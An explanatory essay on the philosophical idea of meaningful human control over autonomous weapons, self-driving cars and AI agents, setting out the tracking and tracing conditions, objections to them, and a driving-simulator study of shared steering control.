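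No sensor is right in every imaginable situation, and many AI systems give only probabilities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow such systems, but say that people must set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system has to respond before it counts as tracking for a particular purpose. Since a system can fail either conditional without failing the other, it seems sensible to set a separate threshold for each. The army may lose an opportunity to attack if the system reports children who are not there, whereas children may die if the system fails to detect them.

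Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people as well as get the facts right. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander may have a new reason to attack, and the system should be able to change its behaviour accordingly. If the commander has decided to spare a site whenever children are there, a system that detects the children perfectly but fires anyway does not track the commander's reasons.

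The full condition requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. A system that merely happened to do the right thing would not meet it, since somebody must be able to show that it would also have done so in other cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail this condition to people acting under the influence of drugs or a phobia, whose minds cause their behaviour but do not rationally control it.

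Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider their account less demanding than others in that it does not require the machine to understand morality. A car that reliably stops for people responds to the reason for stopping, even though it does not understand why a human life matters.

Whether a system tracks can also depend on who is using it. Their paper describes a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the aircraft has. The old crew know this and correct for it, so the gauge tracks the fuel level for them, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. A change of crew can therefore take a system out of meaningful human control, even if its hardware and software stay the same.

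The definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator, and people have to decide whose reasons count in each case. Two people who agree on the definition and on every fact about a weapon may therefore still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracking with the example of a program that distinguishes photographs of wolves from those of huskies. In their account, the program classifies every new picture correctly, but somebody then discovers that it only detects the snow behind the wolves.

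The original experiment, in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), was more artificial. The researchers deliberately trained the program badly, using only 20 photographs chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It then labelled 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

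Such a program is right about a wolf in snow and a husky on grass, but wrong about both animals if the backgrounds are swapped. To track wolves, it would have to answer "wolf" when shown a wolf, and still do so if the wolf were on grass, in a forest or in many other settings. It would also have to withhold that answer if the animal were a husky in any of those settings. The program fails these wider requirements, even though all its answers may be correct in a test where every wolf is in snow.

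To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed ten of the program's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, but the program had classified one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with explanations marking the parts of each image that had led to the answer, only three trusted the program, and 25 mentioned snow.

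No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow anyway. But the large change suggests that explanations can help people verify tracking. In the drone experiment, explanations made people worse at catching mistakes, but those people were judging single verdicts, whereas these students were judging whether a program was sound.

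*Why Should I Trust You?* also reports the same fault in a classifier that nobody had deliberately spoiled. The classifier learned to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right about 94% of the test posts from the collection it was trained on, but only 57.3% of web pages gathered from elsewhere, where guessing would have scored 50%. It relied on clues such as message headers and authors' names. When the researchers removed many of these clues and trained it again, its score fell to 88.6% on the original collection but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who chose between the two versions by their scores on the original collection would have picked the one that was worse at tracking the subject of a text.

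The same could happen with a weapon. If every enemy vehicle in the test images stands on sand, a high score does not show whether the weapon has learned to recognise the vehicles or the sand. The testers have to vary the background, the weather and the viewing angle independently of the target, because the conditionals are about those changed situations.

### An example that did not happen

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give a military example of failed tracking. They write that in the Falklands War of 1982, a British Goalkeeper gun classified an incoming Exocet missile fired by Argentina as friendly because Britain's French allies used missiles of that type. The gun supposedly responded to the make of the missile and not to whether it was hostile.

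The story appears to be a version of an old allegation about HMS Sheffield, a destroyer that an Exocet missile hit on 4 May 1982, killing 20 of the crew. A defence minister told parliament the following year that claims of a mistaken identification were "without foundation" (Hansard, 1983). The minister's word alone would not settle the matter, since the government kept the most embarrassing findings of the naval inquiry secret for decades. But Sheffield carried no Goalkeeper or similar gun that could have made the mistake.

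The government later gave a different explanation (Hansard, 1986). HMS Glasgow detected the attack, but Sheffield's warning equipment did not pick up the same signals because Sheffield's satellite transmitter was interfering with it. By the time the crew understood the threat, it was too late to respond. This is a simpler failure of tracking than the one in the paper, because the equipment could not be relied on to report an attack while the transmitter was on.

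### Tracing

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have been unable to drive any better at that moment. People still blame the driver, who chose to drink while still sober and knew that a drive home would follow. Philosophers say that the responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If someone else had secretly drugged the driver's tea or tampered with the brakes, the responsibility would trace back to that person, and the driver would be cleared.

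In this example, one person makes both the earlier and the later choice. With autonomous systems, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to trace responsibility through several people and the machines that act between them. They use the airline pilot as their model. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that steer them away from nearby aircraft. In a split-second emergency, the pilot is supposed to defer to the system but may override it in some circumstances, such as when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding their own system.

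A pilot in such an emergency may have no good options left. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots must therefore check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone check it for them. A pilot who could have made this check but did not can be responsible for a collision because of that omission, even if nothing they did in the final seconds would have helped.

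However, pilots cannot check everything themselves, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people did careless work that the pilot could not have discovered, the responsibility traces back to that person instead. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty, because a commander cannot carry out the duty to check a weapon if there is no way to find out what it will do.

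The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person must satisfy both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this condition to someone acting after brainwashing, whose behaviour may respond to reasons, but not to their own.

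Tracing a drunk driver's crash leads to a bad choice the driver made, but the tracing condition for autonomous systems requires only that somebody has the right understanding, even if that person has done nothing wrong. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the condition serves mainly to prevent accidents rather than to find a culprit afterwards. Somebody who knows what a machine may do, and expects to answer for it, has the ability and the motive to prevent an accident.

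### Asaro and Roorda

Neither tracking nor tracing refers to the moment of attack, so a weapon could satisfy both while nobody was watching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons. They describe Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell as holding that control always requires a human operator to make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack.

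Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven disagree with Asaro because control does not generally require a person to be close to an effect in time or space. An engineer can be responsible for a bridge that collapses years after its completion. Deciding shortly before an attack is not enough for control either, since the person who presses the button when the light goes on does so every time. Asaro could answer that a decision made close to the attack rests on more recent information. This is a good practical reason to want an operator when conditions change quickly, but a much weaker one when they hardly change.

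Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven largely agree with the critics who doubted that the robots of the time could follow the law of war. Even a robot that could tell civilians from combatants would also have to tell ordinary civilians from those who seemed to be taking part in armed resistance. They conclude that a robot able to start attacks without supervision, in surroundings as disorderly as a modern battlefield, would not be under meaningful human control. This conclusion applies to the machines of 2018, and their account allows that better machines could meet the requirement. They add that some defensive systems may already be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control.

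Mark Roorda takes nearly the opposite view to Asaro. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report his argument that NATO's existing targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under control even if no operator takes part in the attack. Commanders who follow the procedures will use a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. A commander who uses it anywhere else makes a conscious and blameworthy decision and is clearly responsible for it, so Roorda sees no responsibility gap in either case.

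Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a commander can exercise control in advance, and that rules assigning duties to particular people help make those people responsible. But they object that a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that the commander does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before releasing an autonomous drone. The general must compare its accuracy and explosive power with those of crewed weapons, given the civilians nearby, and judge whether it can comply with the law there. The general must also know whether the mission needs closer supervision, whether staff could switch the drone off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A busy general may sign the required form without knowing all this.

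The general may also not feel responsible. Some researchers have argued that people who depend on computers for their decisions come to feel less responsible for the consequences. If so, a commander could follow every NATO procedure and still fail both parts of the tracing condition.

Roorda's argument depends on the claim that a commander who uses a weapon in the wrong place does so knowingly. This is true of a commander who understands the weapon, but one who overestimates it may follow every procedure correctly and still send it into a town in good faith. That commander would then be to blame under the procedures without having had control of the weapon. The disagreement is therefore partly factual, and armies could investigate it by testing what their commanders know about the weapons they release.

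### Controlled crimes and uncontrolled accidents

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control, which may seem odd. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot obey the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the attack's military advantage. The weapon ignores many things that ought to matter, but it responds to everything the commander wants it to respond to, and the commander fully understands what it will do. Both conditions for meaningful human control therefore hold, and the commander is guilty of a deliberate crime.

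A commander who wants to spare civilians might use the same weapon, wrongly believing that it can recognise them. This commander is not in control, because the weapon does not respond to the reason the commander cares about. The worse person therefore has more control over the same weapon. This is less strange given that control here is a condition for responsibility, and a deliberate killer is usually more responsible than someone who kills by mistake. Control gives no protection against people who want to do harm, so it should be only one of the requirements for a weapon.

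The verdict, however, assumes that the commander's reasons are the relevant ones. If the relevant reasons were those of the legislators who wrote the law of war, the criminal's weapon would fail the tracking condition. The definition allows either choice, so a government that adopted these conditions as law would have to specify whose reasons count.

Control can also fail when nobody intends any harm. In the paper's example, the programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they have too little training and overrate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. If the weapon then kills civilians, there is a responsibility gap.

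This verdict depends on how one reads "in a position to understand". The programmers could presumably have realised, if they had thought about it, that others might hold them to account. If that is enough, they satisfy both parts of the tracing condition and there is no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven must therefore mean that people's training and role actually lead them to see their responsibility. But this brings back the difficulty about ownership, because programmers would escape blame for the uses of their work by avoiding thinking about them.

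A partial answer is that an army can use the condition to check whether a system is under control before anyone dies. If the people who understand the weapon are not the people who feel responsible for it, the army can teach commanders the weapon's limits or tell programmers that they will have to answer for what it does. If the army changes nothing, one could argue that the responsibility traces back to whoever organised the work this way.

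### Both conditions applied to a self-driving car

For a self-driving car, the relevant reasons are mostly those of the public. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the car must always obey all traffic rules set by a public authority. It must sometimes also follow unwritten conventions that serve road users, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. It need not respond to the law of armed conflict. How sensitive a machine must be also depends on its setting. A robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

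The people inside a car may therefore not be the ones whose reasons it tracks. Passengers in a driverless taxi who are late for a flight may want it to exceed the speed limit. If it keeps to the limit, they have less control over it, but it is responding to the reasons legislators had for setting the limit. In this sense, a car with nobody at the wheel can be under human control.

The car must also detect its surroundings correctly, and it can fail in two ways. It can detect something that isn't there, as when it brakes for a shadow. This violates the conditional that if no pedestrian were present, the system would not report one. It can also miss a real obstacle, as a car did in 2016 when it misidentified a white truck as part of the sky. This violated the conditional that if there were an obstacle ahead, the system would report it. Engineers can often reduce one error by accepting more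 of the other. For example, a car that brakes on weaker evidence misses fewer obstacles but brakes for more shadows. Improving a car's tracking therefore partly requires deciding which error is worse.

Changing the road, as well as improving the car, can satisfy the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a car that cannot safely interact with pedestrians and cyclists. It might still be under meaningful human control if the road layout prevented it from ever meeting them, for instance by giving autonomous vehicles their own lanes. The car would then need to respond correctly in far fewer kinds of situation, even though it would be no better at recognising cyclists.

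Commanders use the same method when they confine a weapon to an area of open sea with no civilian ships in it. In both cases, control is only as good as the barrier. A painted line will not stop a child from running after a ball, and the car in that lane would be the one least able to cope. A fence would work better, but it would cost more and make the lane harder to cross. Control of the car would then also depend on whoever maintains the fence.

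The tracing condition means that institutions must be designed as well as cars and roads. With assisted cruise control, designers first have to decide which parts of driving to give to the computer, then find out whether real drivers are able and motivated to do the rest when needed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat this as a question for psychologists as much as for engineers. If drivers cannot keep watch over a car that almost never requires them to act, then a rule requiring it is unreasonable, and blaming them for a crash does not restore control.

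The 2016 crash could be a civilian version of the case of the programmers and the commanders. If the engineers knew that the car might miss a truck but relied on the driver to keep watch, while the driver accepted that duty but thought the car could detect trucks, then nobody satisfied both parts of the tracing condition. New liability rules would determine who pays after such a crash, but they would not help the next driver understand what the car cannot detect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want new training and licences for the people who use these cars.

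## Objections to the account and how its defenders reply

The tracking condition assumes that people can say which human reasons are relevant to what a machine does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left that question open, and much of the later criticism begins with it.

### Whose reasons, and which kind?

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by their distance from an action. Suppose a driver has her car steer right. She intends to leave the motorway to get home, so that she can have an early night and do well at work the next day. Her intention to leave the motorway is a near, or "proximal", reason because it is simple and comes just before the turn. Her ambition to do well at work is a distant, or "distal", reason. Values, laws and social norms are also distal reasons, and many of them belong to people outside the car.

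Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, sets out a simple rule that they propose for a car whose reasons conflict:

- The car responds to a near reason if, and only if, that reason does not conflict with a more distant one.
- Of the reasons that pass this test, the car responds to the nearest.

In their example, Lucy's car is taking her home when she decides she wants to drive, and the car hands over the controls. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction in the road, and Lucy is not slowing down. Her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distant reason of safety, so the car takes back the controls.

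The rule handles Lucy well because hardly anyone doubts that safety outranks her wish to drive. But suppose a child runs out and the car can avoid hitting the child only by crossing a solid line, which traffic law forbids. Lucy's intention to swerve conflicts with the law, a more distant reason, so the car is not allowed to act on it. The car will still swerve if the value of the child's life counts as more distant than the law, but distance in time does not settle which is more distant. Whoever ranks the two therefore makes the moral decision before the rule is applied. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept something close to this when they say that reasonable people may disagree about which distant reasons a car should track.

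Herman Veluwenkamp finds an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. This distinction differs from the one between near and distant reasons, because people can be mistaken about long-term choices, such as a career, as well as immediate ones, such as which turning to take next.

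Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's list of reasons includes intentions, plans and goals, which are mostly states of mind. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons instead, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control does. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, such as a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

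Kozlovski doubts that a machine should always ignore bad reasons. It seems sensible for a car to refuse an order to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, but many people would not want a car to refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. Veluwenkamp could answer that adults' freedom to run their own lives is itself a normative reason for the car to obey. Even if that is right, the car's designers have to decide how much weight to give this freedom against the child's interests.

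Veluwenkamp's reading also creates a problem for defenders who use tracking to work out who is responsible. Some of them hold drivers fully responsible for a car's behaviour to the extent that it responds to the drivers' intentions. Unlike intentions, normative reasons may not belong to particular people. For a classical utilitarian, the reason to visit one's mother is the happiness the visit produces, and anyone who could produce the same happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. If all reasons are like this, a weapon's operator and its designer have the same reasons, so the weapon's response to them cannot show which of the two is responsible.

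Defenders could deny that all reasons are like this, but they would then be taking sides in an old dispute in ethics. They could also return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to let the tracing condition alone determine responsibility. On this view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is clearly responsible, because the commander understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. This holds even though the weapon fails the tracking condition, since it does not respond to the strongest reasons against the attack. However, this reply allows somebody to be fully responsible for a weapon that is not under meaningful human control, although the account was meant to keep control and responsibility together.

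### When reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski mainly objects to the assumption that the relevant reasons, once identified and weighed, will favour one action. Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a small rise in lawyers' pay would make law the better choice, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

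Reasons that cannot be measured on a common scale threaten tracking, because a machine has to act even when those reasons do not settle what it should do. Kozlovski imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Their commander could negotiate or punish them, and has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, but Kozlovski finds this absurd, because there is no unit in which to measure such things. Autonomous weapons face the same difficulty with proportionality.

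A defender can reply that tracking never required reasons to pick out a single action. Fischer and Ravizza asked only for a sensible pattern of responses. A weapon with two acceptable courses of action still tracks human reasons if it drops one when the arrival of a school bus makes it unacceptable. The objection applies more strongly to designers who treat a calculated score as the right answer, because they have added their own preferences, perhaps without anyone noticing.

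Kozlovski's case against tracing concerns programs that advise people. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, and the reasons favour neither patient. The doctor may escape blame for following the advice if the program used no improper reason, such as skin colour. But the doctor also has to justify the decision, and "A is younger" is not enough when other considerations favoured B. The choice also does not express the doctor's own values, because it depends on value judgements that somebody built into the program.

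Kozlovski describes several remedies and leaves the choice between them to later work. The program could give no answer in such cases, but it would be of little use if they were common. Its designers could define a vague criterion more exactly. A person could also commit to one option, which, according to the philosopher Ruth Chang, creates a new reason for it. Others would draw lots. Whatever the remedy, it helps if the program reports that its reasons don't settle the choice. The doctor could then truthfully say that either patient was an acceptable choice and that the hospital had agreed beforehand how to choose. This is a real justification that somebody in the hospital could understand and answer for. A car can't consult anyone in time, so its makers would have to settle such cases in advance.

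### Four properties that engineers can look for

Engineers object, more practically, that nobody can build a car from the instruction to respond to the relevant human reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to answer this objection in *Meaningful human control*. Their team of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, which includes van den Hoven, collected ideas for satisfying tracking and tracing and grouped them into four properties that a system should have.

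One example that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use to illustrate the properties is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, as its maker's advertising emphasises. The driver need not hold the wheel but must watch the road at all times, and must take over when the car displays a warning and sounds an alarm. The car does not check whether the driver is watching. It does badly when assessed against the properties it is meant to illustrate.

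The car should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic that the automation can handle. The moral version adds what the car ought to do. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but its proper use is to drive nails. The relevant reasons might include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people, and the maker would have to say what happens when they conflict. This maker seems to have told the public mainly what the car can do.

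The driver's understanding of the situation, including who is in charge, must also be compatible with the car's model of it. This car has no information about the driver's attention, and the driver's idea of what the car can do may come from an advertisement, so each could end up relying on the other to steer.

The third property relates what people answer for to what they can do:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

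People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. The driver has full authority because they can brake or steer at any moment. But their ability to control the car shrinks as their attention wanders, and an alarm in the last second leaves no time to react. The driver is then responsible for more than they are able to control, and blaming them for a crash would be scapegoating.

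Finally, explicit links should connect the car's actions to people who know that they are morally responsible. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the car should know at the time that it is one, and investigators should be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome. For example, the company should have a record of who decided that the car would not monitor its driver, and that person should have understood what was at stake. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

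The four properties thus reveal faults that engineers can correct. The maker could install a camera that watches the driver, sound the alarm earlier, or have the car pull over when the driver does not respond. But engineers cannot use the properties to determine when they have done enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe them as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control, and as matters of degree. Engineers can therefore reject a design that completely lacks one of the properties, but they cannot approve a design just because it has some of each.

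### Control without oversight during operation

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation, which would count against any weapon that nobody can override after launch. Wood (2026) argues that control requires less than this. A requirement that people control every individual attack as it happens, which Wood calls a ban in disguise, would force armies to give up missile-defence systems they have used for years.

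Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Wood that people can exercise control in advance, but Wood also rejects their tracking condition. A thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels might lower the temperature when the owner wears a thick sweater, causing a visiting colleague with a medical condition to suffer. The thermostat did not respond to an important moral reason, but Wood thinks it was under control all along and the owner forgot an obligation. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has control of the gun and uses it criminally.

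Defenders can answer that they count people and institutions as parts of a system, along with devices. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's condition, but the thermostat and its owner together can, if the owner remembers to turn up the heating. Tracking failed because the owner forgot. Both sides blame the owner, so they disagree mainly about what counts as part of the system.

Wood's own method of controlling weapons fits this wider idea of a system. It relies on Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon applies rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop. For example, an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations might be able to tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from building sites,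 launch it at night when farmers are at home, and program it to switch itself off after an hour. Where there are many kinds of heavy vehicle, they can require all the sensors to agree before it attacks. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, they can turn the vibration sensor off. Most of these limits narrow what the weapon might do, bringing it close to what its users want.

Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", because its users decide what should happen and know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. With a "will-offloading" system, people let the machine decide for them. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. A person in the loop approves each strike, but they see the recommendation first, and it influences their judgment. People who trust the software more than themselves may approve whatever it suggests. If Wood is right, a weapon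 that nobody watches can be under better control than one that needs a person's approval for every shot.

Whether a system extends or replaces someone's will seems to depend on the user as much as on the machine. Wood accepts that good design and training can stop recommendations from replacing judgement. But an officer who launches the anti-tank weapon on its factory settings, without asking what triggers it, has left the decision to whoever chose those settings. Wood assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, but a rule that requires competence does not ensure it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven objected to Roorda.

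The argument is strongest for weapons with simple triggers, such as noise and weight, and weaker for those that rely on opaque image recognition. Wood rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, but does not conclude that armies may use every other kind. Wood claims only that a weapon can be under control while nobody oversees it.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Even careful users cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will do. A highly reliable drone sent to map a network of tunnels will do things that nobody predicted, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard infer that it would be unfair simply to assign people responsibility for everything an autonomous weapon does. But the people who design or deploy the weapon can accept this responsibility in what Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit". They hope that nothing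 unintended will happen, and agree beforehand to take the blame if it does.

People who take the gambit must agree to it freely, so an army cannot attach it to a rank. Otherwise, whoever holds the rank might be blamed for something unrelated to what they intended or did. They must also understand the risks, so Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to buy systems with interpretable models, give decision-makers full information about how a weapon was made, and have procedures for correcting mistakes.

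Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill. With a lethal weapon, the people who accept responsibility would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but on the understanding that others would kill them intentionally, not that they would die because a machine behaved in an unintended way.

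Artillery crews kill soldiers they did not aim at, so Taddeo and Blanchard need to explain why a machine's errors are worse than a stray shell. Wood sees no difference in principle if the users know the weapon's limits. Accepting blame also may not make the blame fair. If a government cannot create control by announcing it, operators may not be able to either. Still, volunteers have knowingly chosen to release a risky machine, and others can fairly blame them for that choice, though it is harder to show that this blame fairly extends to every consequence.

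### Welcoming some responsibility gaps

All these proposals assume that responsibility gaps should be closed, but Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome them. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor may be able to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. Danaher follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in comparing such conflicts to conflicts of desire, which can leave regret after they are settled, unlike conflicts of belief. Someone who learns that a wedding took place on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday, but someone who spends the summer in Aruba may still regret not spending it in New York. The doctor's sense of having failed the other patient persists in the same way.

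People cope with a tragic choice by deceiving themselves that it was not tragic, by leaving it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Leaving the choice to others moves the distress onto them, as with the workers who review disturbing posts for Facebook. Taking responsibility exposes people to harsh and often unfair blame. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this helps people only if they do not then insist on tracing responsibility back to a human.

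Ezio Di Nucci objects that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate. If hospital managers let a program divide their budget, they are still responsible for how it does so. Danaher agrees that they must answer for the decision to delegate, but compares them to two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. The farmers are right to ask, and they ask so that someone else will make the decision. Danaher admits that companies might use this argument to escape blame they deserve. He therefore says that people should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and that insurance funds could compensate anyone unexpectedly harmed.

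Kozlovski worries about a doctor who cannot justify choosing patient A, whereas Danaher might be glad that nobody has to justify the choice. But Danaher's argument applies to few of the deaths that worry critics of autonomous machines. A car that classifies a truck as sky, or a weapon that attacks a tractor because it classifies it as a tank, has made a mistake, not a tragic choice. A decision to attack despite the civilians nearby may well be tragic, but the responsibility gap would then spare the attackers a burden while the civilians bore the harm.

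### Blame when a person is in the loop

Many people want a human in the loop so that somebody is to blame when things go wrong. Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that this does not always work. If a ship's gun has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds and fires only while a sailor holds down a button, the sailor is in the loop, but nobody could fairly blame the sailor for a particular mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree with Simpson.

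Simpson's other case concerns surprising advice rather than speed. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game it made a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen with a probability of one in 10,000. The move shocked experts, one of whom thought it was bad, but later commentary suggested that it won the game. A military program might similarly advise a commander to send tanks into a town where an army would normally send infantry. The commander cannot assess this advice by the usual principles, because it contradicts them, and can only consider how reliable the program has been in general. The people who tested and authorised the program are mainly responsible for that reliability. Simpson concludes that a commander who uses the program as instructed is not to blame if the attack ends badly.

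Some person or institution is still responsible, but being responsible is not the same as deserving blame. Simpson thinks that a civilian could die without anyone being blameworthy if the expected good outweighed the risk and the army had made the risk to civilians as low as technology allowed. The army is not allowed to protect its own soldiers by moving danger onto civilians. Such a "blameworthiness gap" is compatible with tracing, which does not require anyone to have done wrong. But tracing would fail if the necessary understanding were spread across a large procurement office and no single person had it.

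Simpson and Wood disagree about commanders who follow advice they cannot assess. Wood thinks people who simply defer to a machine stop acting as moral agents. Simpson thinks commanders have a duty to follow the advice if their army knows doing so leads to better results at less risk. But that may be hard to know. As Simpson points out, armies do not train against their actual enemies, and enemies adapt during a war. A program's record in exercises may therefore be weak evidence that its next recommendation is good.

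### Tracking and tracing for AI agents

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, adapt the account to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she checked every reply, the agent would be of little use to her, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would discover some harms too late. They propose that she write a "normative agenda" beforehand, containing rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer a decision to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Tracking here mainly concerns distant reasons, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. A human secretary would learn these through training and conversation, but the agent needs them stated explicitly. For responsibility,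 Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability", under which the research leader must answer for harm even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Unlike the moral gambit, this does not depend on her volunteering. She may also have to answer for a harm she did not think to guard against, and may learn of the omission only when someone complains.

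## Human control in cars, with and without a driver at the wheel

The driver of a partly automated car has to catch a mistake while it is happening, whereas the research leader described by Baum and colleagues can inspect her agent's work at the end of the day. Most self-steering cars on sale still need a driver to watch the road the whole time and take over when something goes wrong, while the software steers and controls the speed. To test how much control this leaves the driver, researchers have had to find aspects of tracking and tracing that they can count.

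### Drivers in a simulator

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, started from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from the two conditions. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers in Delft, and gave each a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road and had to overtake nine slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. Participants had no pedals and could only steer.

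Each person drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times in each of two modes. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the software turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the software's push. In "traded control", the software steers alone until the driver turns the wheel with more than a small force. The software then stops steering, and gradually resumes once the driver has eased off for one second. On every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system might make such mistakes and that they would have to intervene.

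After each drive, the participants gave ratings from 1 to 10. The questions closest to tracking asked whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, and whether the two were working towards the same goal. The question closest to tracing asked whether they felt responsible. Another asked whether they had enough control. Meanwhile the simulator recorded what they did, including how fast they reacted, how often they took over and how much they and the software worked against each other. George and colleagues calculated this last quantity as:

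conflict = −(driver's turning force × software's turning force)

Forces in one direction count as positive and forces in the other as negative, so the result is positive only when the driver and the software push in opposite directions.

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the ratings and the recorded behaviour, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Fifteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 54% of the time if no links existed, but this result was strong enough (p = 0.001) that chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the software followed the same pre-recorded path whoever was driving, and tracking requires a car to behave differently when people's reasons differ. Drivers could therefore feel understood by a car that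 did not track their reasons.

Contrary to one prediction, people who took longer to react to the failure felt more in control, though the evidence for this link is weaker. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make people feel more in control. The result is still a reason not to rely on questionnaires, since a late reaction is plainly worse for the motorcyclist. George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not show that a driver is in control.

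With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less force and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcycle than in the other mode. They also tended to give higher ratings for control and understanding. Part of the difference in reaction times, but not in safety margin, may exist because the researchers detected reactions differently in each mode.

Responsibility ratings were high in both modes. Telling people they are responsible seems to be enough to make them feel responsible, even when the car's design makes it hard for them to prevent a crash. A carmaker could therefore raise this score with a warning label, without teaching drivers what the car can do, so the score measures only half of the tracing condition.

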